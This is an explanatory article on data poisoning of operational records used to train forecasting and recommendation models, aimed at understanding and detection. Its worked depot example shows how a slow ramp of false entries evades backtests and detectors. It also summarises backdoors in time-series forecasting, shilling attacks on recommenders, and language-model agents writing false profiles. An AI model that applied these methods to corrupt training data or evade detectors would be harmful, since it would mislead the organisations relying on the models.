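# Detecting data poisoning in operational records used to train AI models

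## What are operational records, and how can they be poisoned?

Operational records are the data an organisation keeps as a by-product of its work, such as stock movements, sensor readings, repairs and orders. A warehouse records each part that leaves the shelf to track what remains, and a power plant logs temperatures so that its operators can monitor them. These records accumulate over years, and organisations train machine-learning models on them. A forecasting model estimates next month's demand from past demand. A recommendation model suggests actions based on what people did in similar cases, for example which part a mechanic should replace at the next service.

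Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. The attacker does not have to modify the model directly or break into the computer that runs it, because ordinary training on the altered data changes the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and models trained on tables of medical and financial data.

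### The path of one record

In an invented depot that keeps spare parts for a fleet of vehicles, a mechanic takes four filters from a shelf and a scanner at the counter records them. In a factory, a flow meter or vibration sensor does the same job. Whoever controls that instrument can produce a false reading at the source, and every later step will process the false value correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version of this for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants. Because the signals shift as a plant operates, operators often retrain the detectors that guard these systems on data from normal operation. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can poison the detector so that it misses the real attack later.

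After the scan, a clerk adds a job number and confirms the quantity. A dishonest clerk can enter six instead of four, or record an issue of stock that never took place. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, says that insiders with a grievance typically insert conspicuous errors or destructive contamination, while those recruited by a rival firm, a criminal group or a foreign service plant subtle changes meant to last. If this is right, the insiders who matter most for detection are the least likely to leave obvious signs.

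The row then stays in a database, perhaps for years, where anyone with write access can change it. Unlike a false entry, a later edit can alter several years of records in an afternoon, long after the people who might remember the true figures have moved on. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, tells organisations to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in.

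Someone with the same access can also remove rows. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, which leaves out deletion. Bitdefender, a security vendor, lists deletion as a separate technique and says that a model trained without the missing cases makes consistent errors in similar situations. A definition that includes deletion is better for operational records, because selective deletion can distort the history even when every remaining number is correct.

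Before training, an analyst or a script cleans the data by dropping duplicates, filling gaps, discarding implausible values and adding individual slips into weekly totals. This helps against crude errors, but Hershkovitz points out that it can also remove the superficial irregularities that might have revealed tampering. Suppose a clerk in the invented depot books thirty false issues, all a few minutes before midnight. The slips look odd side by side, but the weekly total shows only a somewhat busy week. An attacker can also target the cleaning rules, since whoever sets the threshold for "implausible" decides which true records are left out of training.

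Many models also need a label, the correct answer attached to each training example. In a demand forecast, the label is the quantity issued in the following period, so a false issue record also creates a false label. In a maintenance file, the label is an outcome that somebody writes down after the event, such as "bearing failed" or "no fault found". A mechanic who marks sound bearings as failed trains the model to recommend replacing bearings too early. NIST calls this kind of change label flipping.

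Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions come as close as possible to the recorded values. Most organisations whose operations change must also retrain the model, which means fitting it again, on a schedule or continuously, with newly collected records included. Retraining keeps the model up to date, but it also lets a falsifier who missed the first training run poison the model through the records used in any later one.

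### Poisoning, honest error and real change

False numbers can come from honest mistakes as well as from attacks. A clerk types 1,000 instead of 100, a scanner reads one label twice, or somebody counts boxes where the form asks for pieces. The direction of the errors does not always distinguish mistakes from falsification. A sensor that slowly loses its calibration can err in the same direction for months, and the resulting records may look just like ones that someone falsified gradually.

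A storekeeper who records false stock issues to cover a theft alters the records deliberately, but may not know that a model trains on them. Strictly, this is fraud rather than data poisoning, because the storekeeper did not intend to change what a model learns, but the model still goes wrong. Tests on the data can find false records, but establishing the motive takes an investigation.

Concept drift is a real change over time in the process that the records describe. For example, a depot may issue more parts because its fleet has grown or a supplier has shipped a batch that wears out sooner. The records are accurate, but the model is out of date. Official guidance uses a related term, "data drift", which the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises as the decline of a model's performance as its inputs evolve. NSA's guidance treats drift and maliciously modified data as separate risks, but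 its table of the AI lifecycle places both in the last two stages, when a system is in use and its owner is monitoring it. Organisations also gather new records for retraining during these stages.

So a file whose values creep upward has at least three possible explanations, and the creep alone is not enough to tell which is correct. Concept drift methods do not settle the question either. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that they do not directly address poisoning, because many attacks leave the model's validation performance unchanged.

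### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning when the attack occurs. Poisoning occurs at the training stage and can serve two of the attacker goals in the taxonomy. One is an availability breakdown, which denies people reliable use of the system. The other is an integrity violation, which makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker.

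Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. In the invented depot, an attacker might scramble the quantities for thousands of parts until planners gave up on the forecasts. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring standard performance measures usually reveals such an attack, because the measures fall so far.

A falsifier who wants the depot to overstock one part has a narrower aim, called an integrity violation. In NIST's terms, targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions for a small number of chosen cases. Subpopulation poisoning, a related attack, affects every case that shares some feature. A lasting bias in the forecasts for one part number fits the description of subpopulation poisoning fairly well. The other forecasts stay good and the average accuracy over the whole catalogue barely changes, while the supplier of that part receives larger orders than the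 depot needs. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for subpopulation poisoning.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. In the first published example, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. In operational records, the pattern could be a rare combination of fields, such as a certain supplier code with a certain quantity. A backdoor takes more work than a plain bias because the attacker must influence both the training records and the later live input. Most of the research concerns images, so it provides rather little evidence about how well a backdoor would work in a stock ledger.

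The attacker capability that matters most here is training data control, the power to insert or modify some of the training records. A clerk has it over his own entries. A technician who can alter a sensor reading but not the inspector's verdict works under what the taxonomy calls a label limit. An attack under that limit is clean-label poisoning, in which the inputs are false but the labels are genuine. Attackers who directly control the model's parameters commit model poisoning, a different problem that leaves the records untouched.

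An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where he knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where he knows little or nothing about how the system works. Gray-box covers everything in between. The clerk at the invented depot starts near the black-box end. If he learns that planners refit the model every quarter on the past two years of issues, he has gray-box knowledge. Many of the strongest attacks in the literature use mathematical optimisation to find the best poisoned samples, and these attacks may need white-box access. But a clerk who wants to raise a demand forecast only has to know that forecasts follow past demand.

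### Gradual and abrupt poisoning in an invented depot

Gradual poisoning spreads changes over many records or a long period, so that each altered record looks plausible. Abrupt poisoning concentrates the changes in a few records or a short time.

Suppose weekly issues of one spare part have a true mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. The mean is the sum of the weekly figures divided by the number of weeks. The standard deviation measures how far the weeks typically lie from the mean. To compute it from a sample, we square each week's difference from the mean, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of weeks, and take the square root. For example, five weeks with issues of 98, 114, 86, 102 and 100 add up to 500, so their mean is 100. The differences from the mean are −2, 14, −14, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 400. Dividing by 4 gives 100, so the standard deviation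 is 10.

If the weekly figures follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of weeks fall between 90 and 110, and about 95% fall between 80 and 120. An experienced storekeeper would not find a week of 113 unusual.

A falsifier now adds 0.25 units in week 1, 0.5 in week 2, and so on for a year. If *x* is the true issue in week *t*, the ledger shows

recorded issue = *x* + 0.25 × *t*

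(Parts come in whole numbers, of course, so the fractions stand for averages.)

| Week | Units added | Average recorded issue | Addition in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100.25 | 0.025 |
| 13 | 3.25 | 103.25 | 0.325 |
| 26 | 6.5 | 106.5 | 0.65 |
| 39 | 9.75 | 109.75 | 0.975 |
| 52 | 13 | 113 | 1.3 |

By the end of the year, the record includes about 5,200 units that were drawn and 344.5 that the falsifier made up. The recorded weekly mean is about 106.6, and the standard deviation has risen from 10 to roughly 10.7, a change that few people would notice. Even the largest addition, 13 units, is within ordinary variation, because a week with no false units reaches 113 or more about one time in ten.

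If the falsifier added the same 344.5 units in a single week, the ledger would show about 444, more than 34 standard deviations above the mean, and anyone who glanced at the sheet would ask what had happened. In an intermediate case, the falsifier adds 13 units every week from the first week. Each record still looks plausible on its own, but the series jumps at a definite date, unlike the series with the slow ramp.

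Deletion has a smaller effect in the same invented ledger. If somebody removed the five lowest weeks from a year of accurate records, the mean would rise by about 2 units, even though every remaining figure would be true.

The disadvantage of gradual falsification is that the falsifier needs access for a whole year and needs the depot to keep feeding new records to the model.

### How much public evidence there is

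Very little is known about how often operational records are poisoned. Vectra AI is a security vendor with a commercial reason to quote a high figure, but its page *Data poisoning* reports that none of the analyst or survey sources checked for it contained an incidence figure.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process, and they list three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects malware samples, so that classifiers would misclassify that family. All three systems took data from the public and kept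 updating on it, and the attackers relied on those updates. A depot's ledger is closed to the public, which removes the easiest way in, but models trained on it are also updated with new entries, and an insider already has the access an outsider would have to gain.

Hershkovitz is more alarmed and writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". But two of the memorandum's four "real-world" case studies are research demonstrations. One showed that an attacker could corrupt web-scale training sets through Wikipedia edits and expired internet domains. The other, by Jagielski and colleagues in 2018, poisoned a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patient data. The attack changed the predicted dose for three quarters of the patients by an average of about 93%, but no patient received such a dose. The other two cases are Tay and the Pravda network,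 a group of pro-Kremlin websites with more than 1,900 links in Wikipedia's various language editions. These links are well documented, but it is harder to establish how much they changed any trained model.

The warfarin experiment comes closest to operational records because it targeted a model that predicts a number from rows in a table. It shows that an attacker who optimises his false rows can badly mislead such a model. It does not show how often anyone tries this, or whether the rows would pass a working organisation's checks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still leaves to future work the situation that is normal for a depot, where the attacker controls only part of the training pipeline or the defender validates the data before training.

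None of these documented incidents involves a stock ledger, a plant's sensor history or a maintenance log. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but the evidence is weak because a successful gradual attack would seldom appear on a public list. If a clerk overstated how many units of one part were issued from stock, the company would probably treat it as fraud rather than data poisoning if it caught him, and would otherwise see only a forecast that ran a little high.

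## How does a falsified history distort a forecasting model?

Most of the methods that organisations use to forecast stock, staffing or electricity demand split a history into a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. The level is the typical size of recent values. The trend is how much the level rises or falls from one period to the next, and the seasonal pattern consists of the regular differences between weekdays, months or times of year. The model treats whatever is left as noise. Its forecast for a future week is the current level, plus the trend multiplied by the number of weeks ahead, plus the seasonal difference for that week.

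A false level raises every later forecast by the same amount. If the falsifier in the invented depot books 13 extra units of a part each week, a model that learns the level from those records will forecast about 113 units a week instead of 100. A false trend causes larger errors in forecasts further ahead. The slow ramp reaches 13 false units in week 52, and a model that extends the line for another year will forecast 126 units for week 104, even if nobody falsifies another record.

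Seasonal patterns are easy to distort because a model has few examples of each season. Three years of records contain only three Decembers. If a falsifier books 60 false issues in one of them and the model averages the three, its forecast for every later December will be 20 units too high. Those 60 units are only about 0.4% of the roughly 15,600 that mechanics drew over the three years. A clerk could even change the pattern without inventing any units, by putting December dates on some November slips.

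### Exponential smoothing on the depot's ledger

Simple exponential smoothing, an old and very common method, keeps only a level. Each week it corrects the last forecast by a fixed fraction of the amount by which that forecast missed. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest record, the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (recorded issue − old forecast)

The newest record therefore has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the next 0.128 and so on, with each weight a fifth smaller than the last.

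Suppose the invented depot applies this rule to the ledger with the slow ramp, starting from a correct forecast of 100. We can leave the random variation aside for now and follow the averages. In week 1 the ledger shows 100.25, so the forecast misses by 0.25 and rises by a fifth of that, to 100.05. In week 2 the ledger shows 100.5 and the miss is 0.45. Every week the correction removes a fifth of the old miss, while the ramp adds another 0.25:

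next miss = 0.8 × old miss + 0.25

The miss stops growing when the fifth that the correction removes equals the 0.25 that the ramp adds, so 0.2 × miss = 0.25 and the miss is 1.25. (Written out in full, the miss in week *t* is 1.25 × (1 − 0.8^*t*), which has already reached 1.18 in week 13.)

After 52 weeks, the depot forecasts demand for week 53. The falsified record for that week will average 100 + 0.25 × 53 = 113.25. The forecast lags behind that by 1.25, so it is 112, while true demand is still 100.

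| Week | Average recorded issue | Forecast for that week | Miss against the ledger | Excess over true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.25 | 100.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 103.25 | 102.07 | 1.18 | 2.07 |
| 26 | 106.50 | 105.25 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 39 | 109.75 | 108.50 | 1.25 | 8.50 |
| 53 | 113.25 | 112.00 | 1.25 | 12.00 |

A smaller weight would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it. With a weight of 0.05, the forecast for week 53 would still be about 108.6. The smaller weight would also make forecasts less accurate whenever the depot's demand really grew, because the model would lag behind real growth as well as false growth.

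If the falsifier had put all 344.5 false units into one week, the next forecast would have jumped by 68.9 units, and the excess would then have shrunk by a fifth each week. The slow ramp never produces such a peak, but it adds just as much to the forecasts in the long run. The weights in exponential smoothing add up to one, so each false unit eventually adds exactly one unit to the sum of all later forecasts, whenever it enters the ledger. With the ramp, the forecasts exceed true demand by 284.5 units in total during the first year and, if the falsifier then stops, by another 60 units while the bias fades.

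### Why a backtest can pass a biased model

Organisations usually judge a forecasting model with a backtest, which compares its forecasts with past records withheld from its training. In the invented depot, the withheld records come from the same ledger as the training data. They contain nearly as many false units as the forecast, so most of the bias cancels out when the depot subtracts one from the other.

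Random variation hides the remaining error. True weekly issues have a standard deviation of 10, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 100. The forecast also varies slightly because it reacts to each week's chance highs and lows, and with a weight of 0.2 this adds a variance of 100 × 0.2/1.8, or about 11.1. On a clean ledger, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is therefore √111.1, or about 10.54 units. The ramp adds a steady miss of 1.25, whose square is about 1.56, so the typical miss on the poisoned ledger rises only to √112.7, or about 10.61 units.

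No planner would react to a difference of 0.07 units. Measured against true demand, the same forecast has a typical error of √(111.1 + 144), or about 16 units, but the depot cannot calculate this because it has no record of true demand.

A stricter backtest is only slightly better at revealing the falsification. Suppose the depot fits the model on the first 39 weeks and uses it to forecast the last 13 all at once. The model forecasts 108.75 for each of those weeks, while the recorded averages climb from 110 to 113. The typical error is about 10.9, only 4% larger than with a clean ledger.

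A planner could also average the misses with their signs, so that highs and lows cancel. Over the year, the forecasts would average about 1.15 units a week below the ledger. On a clean ledger, this average would usually be within about 0.3 of zero, so a careful planner would notice the shortfall, but would naturally conclude that demand is growing and the model needs a trend.

If the planner fits a straight line to the 52 weeks instead, the line's typical error on the next record is about 10.4 units, compared with 10.6 for exponential smoothing. A planner who uses the backtest correctly will therefore choose the line, even though it is the more biased model. Its average forecast for week 53 is 113.25, further from the truth than exponential smoothing's 112, and for week 78 it is 119.5.

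Automatic tuning has a similar effect. If demand has a constant mean, the best smoothing weight is close to zero, because a long average is more accurate than a short one. On the ledger with the ramp, the weight with the smallest long-run squared error is about 0.13, so the falsified history also makes the model more responsive to whatever the falsifier writes next.

A backtest is better at detecting falsification that starts or stops within the period it covers. If the falsifier goes on leave after week 52, the first genuine record will be 100 on average, against a forecast of 112. But the genuine records will then look anomalous, and a cleaning rule that discards sudden drops might remove them.

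### From forecasts to orders to later records

Forecasts also influence the records that later train the model. Suppose the invented depot orders each week exactly what it forecasts. Over the first year it buys about 5,484 units and mechanics use 5,200, so about 284 surplus units are left on the shelf. But the ledger shows about 5,544 units issued, 60 more than the depot bought. Stock therefore appears to be falling, which gives the planner a reason to order even more.

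(If the false issues cover up a theft, the parts are gone and there is no such surplus.)

When a part is plentiful, mechanics may replace it early, or the depot may send some to another site. These issues are real, and the clerk records them accurately. Suppose that for every ten units by which the forecast exceeds 100, real issues rise by two. The same ramp then pushes the forecast for week 53 to about 114.6 instead of 112. After the falsifier stops, the bias fades by 16% a week rather than 20%. Some of the extra demand in the records is now real, so inspecting the individual slips would find nothing wrong with it.

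Feedback can be stronger when the falsifier lowers the figures. A ledger of issued stock records what left the shelf, which may be less than what mechanics asked for. If the depot orders too little and the shelf runs empty, the next records will be low even if they are accurate, and the low forecast will seem correct. The model may not recover even after the falsification ends, unless the depot keeps a buffer of stock or also records the requests it could not fill.

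### Experiments on electricity load

Researchers have studied falsified forecasting data most closely for electricity load, the total power that customers draw. Grid operators forecast load to decide which power stations to run. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) tests how tampering with the load history affects four kinds of model. It takes a public data set from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, multiplies randomly selected load values by random factors, and has each model forecast a year ahead.

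Luo, Hong and Fang tested four forecasting models on falsified data: support vector regression, multiple linear regression, an artificial neural network and fuzzy interaction regression. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, was the most robust. Multiple linear regression came a close second, although it squares each error and so should be much more sensitive to extreme values. Fuzzy interaction regression was the least robust. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the attacks became large, so choosing a more robust model offers only limited protection.

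If somebody raises 30% of the load values by 20%, the average load in the records is 6% too high. Ordinary regression estimates the average load for a given hour, month and temperature, so its forecasts are also about 6% too high. More data does not help, because the false average remains the same.

*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) applies such attacks to a standard regression model that predicts New England's hourly load from a linear trend, the hour, the weekday, the month and the temperature, using 285 input variables. The attacks raise or lower up to 80% of the load values by random percentages. Training on raised values makes the model overestimate load, which wastes money, while training on lowered values makes it underestimate load, which increases the risk of brownouts. On untouched data, a robust version of the regression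 has an average error of 4.1%, almost the same as the standard model. The preprint has a placeholder instead of a conclusion, so its claims about robustness deserve some caution.

The New England experiment trains a forecasting model on data from 2013 and 2014 and tests it on data from 2015. It can measure the damage because the altered values are known and there is a genuine year for comparison. The depot can't measure damage this way because it doesn't know which values were altered and has no genuine year to compare against.

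The attacks in these two studies also differ from gradual poisoning because they scatter changes at random, and many of the changes are large. Robust regression makes use of this by giving less influence to records that look doubtful. *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2023) does so with a weight for each observation. In the invented depot, the falsifier alters every weekly record slightly, so the model has no untouched majority to rely on.

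*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, lists ramps and smooth curves among the known forms of attack, alongside pulses, scaling and random changes. Jiao, Tang and colleagues write in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* that extreme outliers are easy to identify, but that carefully designed changes can escape detection and still seriously affect the forecast.

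According to the review, forecasts of retail sales and airline demand are vulnerable, as electricity forecasts are. That seems right, since nothing in the depot calculation depends on the product. But electricity load is unusually regular and strongly linked to temperature, so a grid operator can also use temperature to judge whether a value makes sense. A depot has no similar check on demand for a spare part unless it also records how many hours its vehicles run.

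### Backdoors in forecasting models

A ramp biases every forecast, but a backdoor affects only those made when its pattern, called a trigger, is in the recent data. Until 2024, research on backdoors in time series dealt with classification. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu et al., 2024) extended the idea to multivariate forecasting, where one model predicts many related series together, such as the traffic at hundreds of road sensors. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang et al., 2025) applied backdoors to much longer forecasts, and *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) added a delay between the trigger and its effect.

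In all three attacks, a short trigger in the training data precedes a shape the attacker wants the model to predict. The model learns that the shape follows the trigger, so it predicts the shape when the attacker later writes the trigger into the live data.

The three groups tested whether anomaly detectors could find the altered data. All three used USAD, a neural network that learns what normal data look like, and two also used GDN, which learns how the series relate to one another. The table reports each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen altered point as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

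| Work | Share of training data altered | Longest forecast | Access the attacker needs | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3% of time points, in 30% of the series | 12 steps | Training data and live data | 0.50–0.65 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 10% of samples, or as little as 1% | 720 steps | Training data, the training process and live data | 0.44–0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3% of time points, in 30% of the series | 12 steps | The whole training set and live data | 0.49–0.53 |

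Lin and colleagues attacked three neural forecasting models, using three sets of traffic readings, one of weather readings and one of readings from electricity transformers. On the first traffic set, the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's chosen shape was 35.6 for clean models and 17.5 for poisoned ones. Without a trigger, the poisoned models missed real traffic by 18.2 on average, against 17.3 for clean models. The poisoned models therefore followed the attacker's shape about as closely as they followed real traffic, and lost little of their ordinary accuracy. A backtest on data without the trigger would again show nothing unusual.

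Optimising the trigger explains only part of the fall in the gap, because a random trigger in the same positions already brought it down to 22.0. This matters for operational records because a clerk is unlikely to have the skill or computing power to optimise a trigger, but could repeat an odd pattern.

Xiang and colleagues tested six models on seven data sets of electrical transformer readings, household and business electricity use, weather and exchange rates. The gap between the forecast and the attacker's intended shape averaged about 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for models poisoned with the 2024 method and 0.29 for models poisoned with their own, while the error on clean inputs rose by less than 1%. The 2024 method, which worked on 12-step forecasts, therefore had very little effect on 96-step forecasts.

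They also ran the detectors on the 2024 attack and found it easier to detect than its inventors had. On three of the transformer sets, both detectors separated the attack's poisoned data from clean data with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80, which is well above chance but still wouldn't help an operator much. On the set with an AUC of 0.80, GDN flagged only about 6% of the altered points at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than picking points at random.

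The detectors did work on cruder changes. When the researchers shifted values by three standard deviations, the AUC rose to between 0.63 and 1.00. In all these tests, the detectors had trained on data known to be clean, which an organisation that suspects its records may not have.

The strongest results depend on access that someone falsifying records would lack. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outside company that the victim gives its data to for training. The company can therefore change the training objective to give the few poisoned samples extra weight. Restoring the standard objective in a test on one transformer dataset removed more than half of the effect. The gap between the model's forecast and the attacker's intended shape rose from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.78 for a clean model. The attacker in this test could still adjust the trigger during training, which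 a clerk or technician could not do.

Retraining can also remove this kind of backdoor. Further training on a clean half of the original data removed between 86% and 95% of the effect on three data sets. With 5% of the data, it removed between 18% and 52%.

Liu and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the attacker, who can edit the whole training set but knows nothing about the model. Their attack can also delay the attacker's chosen shape until a later point in the forecast, and that point can differ between series. The trigger and the strange forecast need not be next to each other, so an investigator who looks only at the records just before a bad forecast could miss the cause.

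The gains over earlier methods vary a lot between datasets. On weather data, the average gap fell from 23.2 with the 2024 method to 3.5. On the first traffic dataset, it fell from 22.0 to 17.2, but a simple baseline that copied its triggers from real data had already reached 18.6.

An insider at the invented depot would have practical problems with such an attack. The benchmark series in Xiang and colleagues' tests have between about 7,600 and 70,000 time points, so even 1% of them leaves room to repeat the trigger many times. One part number in a weekly ledger produces 52 records a year, and 3% of those is one or two weeks, which is hardly enough for a model to learn a rare pattern. Altering 30% of the series would also mean falsifying the records of hundreds or thousands of parts. The ramp requires neither a repeated trigger nor changes to so many parts' records, and it works on one of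 the simplest forecasting methods.

The backdoor research applies better to sensor histories. A plant may record dozens of related signals every few seconds, and a technician who controls one instrument can write to both the stored history and the live feed.

All three groups trained their models from scratch on the poisoned series. Some organisations now use forecasting models already trained on large collections of other series, which need only the organisation's recent history as input. A falsifier in the depot cannot reach most of that training data, so planting a backdoor should be harder for him. Pretraining should not protect against the ramp, however, because the model continues the series it receives and cannot detect that the last 52 values are false.

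## How does a falsified history distort a recommendation model?

A recommendation model compares options, so a falsifier only has to change their order. If the options are close, a few false records can be enough.

Some recommenders rank items for each user based on what people have bought, rated or requested. Others recommend the action with the best recorded outcomes, such as the repair that most often fixed a given fault.

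### Collaborative filtering and false profiles

Most research on poisoned rankings concerns collaborative filtering, which recommends items to one person on the basis of other people's behaviour. The classic version first measures how similar each pair of users is. Two users have a high similarity if they tend to rate the same items above their own averages and the same items below. The model then predicts a user's rating of an item from the most similar users, or neighbours, who have rated it:

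predicted rating = user's own average + sum of (similarity × neighbour's deviation) / sum of similarities

A neighbour's deviation is their rating of the item minus their own average rating.

Suppose workshops served by the invented depot rate parts from 1 to 5, and the ordering screen suggests parts to each workshop. One workshop's average rating is 3, and two of its neighbours have rated a new brake pad. The neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 rated the pad one point below its own average, and the neighbour with a similarity of 0.4 rated it one point above. The weighted deviation is (−0.8 + 0.4)/1.2, or about −0.33, so the predicted rating is 3 − 0.33 = 2.67 and the pad is unlikely to appear on the screen.

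Now somebody adds three false workshops. Their ratings of ordinary parts are unremarkable, which gives each a similarity of 0.6 to the real workshop. All three rate the pad 5, against an average of 3.6, so the weighted deviation becomes (−0.4 + 3 × 0.6 × 1.4)/3, or about 0.71. The predicted rating rises to 3.71, although no real workshop has changed its ratings.

Researchers call such attacks shilling. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes an early, influential experiment that built on attack studies by O'Mahony and colleagues. Lam and Riedl took about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and added 25, 50 or 100 false users to promote or demote 22 chosen films. Even 100 false users made up only about 1.3% of all users.

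Before the attack, the average user's top 40 contained 0.57 of the chosen films. The most effective promotion attack used 100 false users who rated other films close to each film's average, and it raised that number to about 11.5, an increase of 1,918%. The average prediction error over all films rose by only 0.019 points on the five-point scale, and none of the 24 attacks raised it by more than 0.023. As with the forecasts in the previous section, an operator who watches overall accuracy could easily miss the change.

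Lam and Riedl also tested a version that compares items instead of users. It predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films. The same attack was much less effective against this version, probably because false users can change which films count as similar but not the real user's own ratings. After the strongest promotion attack, the average top 40 contained less than one of the chosen films. The results were also erratic, since one attack meant to demote the films made them appear more often.

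Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote in the version that compares users. Lam and Riedl therefore suggest that operators get some ratings of new items from a trusted source. A newly stocked part in the depot has the same weakness, because it has few genuine records to outweigh the false ones.

### Detecting false profiles

In their 2004 study, Lam and Riedl had each false user rate every film in the catalogue, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily find these users by looking for people with too many ratings. Later attackers gave each false user a realistic number of ratings, so detectors had to look for subtler signs.

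Detectors based on profile statistics check each user separately for ratings that differ too much from the average or for an unusual mixture of items. Group detectors look for sets of users who favour the same items, an approach that goes back at least to *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System* by Su, Zeng and Chen. Timing detectors look for users who act at the same time, such as twenty new accounts rating one product in the same week. Some detectors combine these signs.

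Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, compared four older detectors with two based on language models. They used data on films (about 6,000 users), news articles (about 50,000) and clothing (about 10,600). On each dataset they ran six attacks to promote five items, adding one false user for every 100 genuine ones. The table gives the average share of false users that each detector found, followed by the share of genuine users it wrongly flagged.

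| Detector | What it examines | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Individual profiles | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
| CBS | How suspicion spreads between linked users and items | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| GAGE | Groups | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | Groups, including synchronised ratings | 58.9% / 10.1% | 81.4% / 17.1% | 65.0% / 7.7% |
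| Llama-3-70B | Profiles and item descriptions | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | Profiles and item descriptions | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.2% | 99.7% / 0.5% |

Even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because the film data contain 6,040 genuine users and only about 60 false ones. CBS finds 57 of the false users but also flags about 96 genuine users, so most of its alarms are wrong. PCA-VarSelect finds about 13 false users and raises more than 1,000 false alarms, which would make it useless to an investigator.

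The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On the film data, GAGE found every false user in one attack and none in three others, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect cannot rely on the average.

The language-model detectors work in two steps. A filter that needs little computation first picks out users who closely resemble another user or concentrate on unpopular items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history to assess whether a real person would have chosen them. Llama-3-70B does this second step without special training, while SemanticShield is a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained for the task.

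SemanticShield was trained on examples of the same six attacks used to test it, so the near-perfect scores in the table are not very surprising. Two attacks that were absent from its training provide a better test. It still found between 96.7% and 100% of the false users and wrongly flagged at most 0.51% of genuine ones.

The attacks again had little effect on general measures of quality. On the film data, the items users went on to choose appeared in their top 50 recommendations 34.3% of the time, compared with 34.7% before the attack.

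### Profiles written by language models

A language model can also write the false profiles. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, simulate customers rating and reviewing products. They used Amazon data on books, car products and pet supplies, with 880 to 3,441 genuine users, and added 5% as many false users.

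The measure is how often the promoted product appears in a user's top ten recommendations. The table shows the results for NMF, a standard recommender that uses only ratings, alongside those for false profiles made by older methods.

| Product data | Profiles written by the language model | Random ratings | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 18.9% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| Car products | 6.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
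| Pet supplies | 9.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% |

The new profiles were therefore not always the most effective, but they outperformed the older methods on all three sets against a neural version of the same recommender. For pet supplies, they reached 18.9%, compared with 15.8% for the best older method. Against two recommenders that also use reviews, they put the promoted book into only 1.1% and 0.6% of top tens, which was more than the older methods achieved but a small effect for so many false users.

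Two detectors, one trained on labelled examples and one not, did worst on the profiles written by the language model. Gu and colleagues did not test whether a detector could recognise the generated reviews, and most existing detectors look only at ratings. Li and colleagues did not test SemanticShield on profiles written by a language model, so it is unclear whether a detector that reads item descriptions would catch a false customer whose choices come from a similar kind of model.

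In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent coordinate a group of others that switched roles during the attack. They report that, with the same number of false profiles, the group promoted its item more than strong earlier attacks did, harmed other recommendations less and made representative detectors less effective. They conclude that defences may have to handle adaptive campaigns as well as isolated false profiles.

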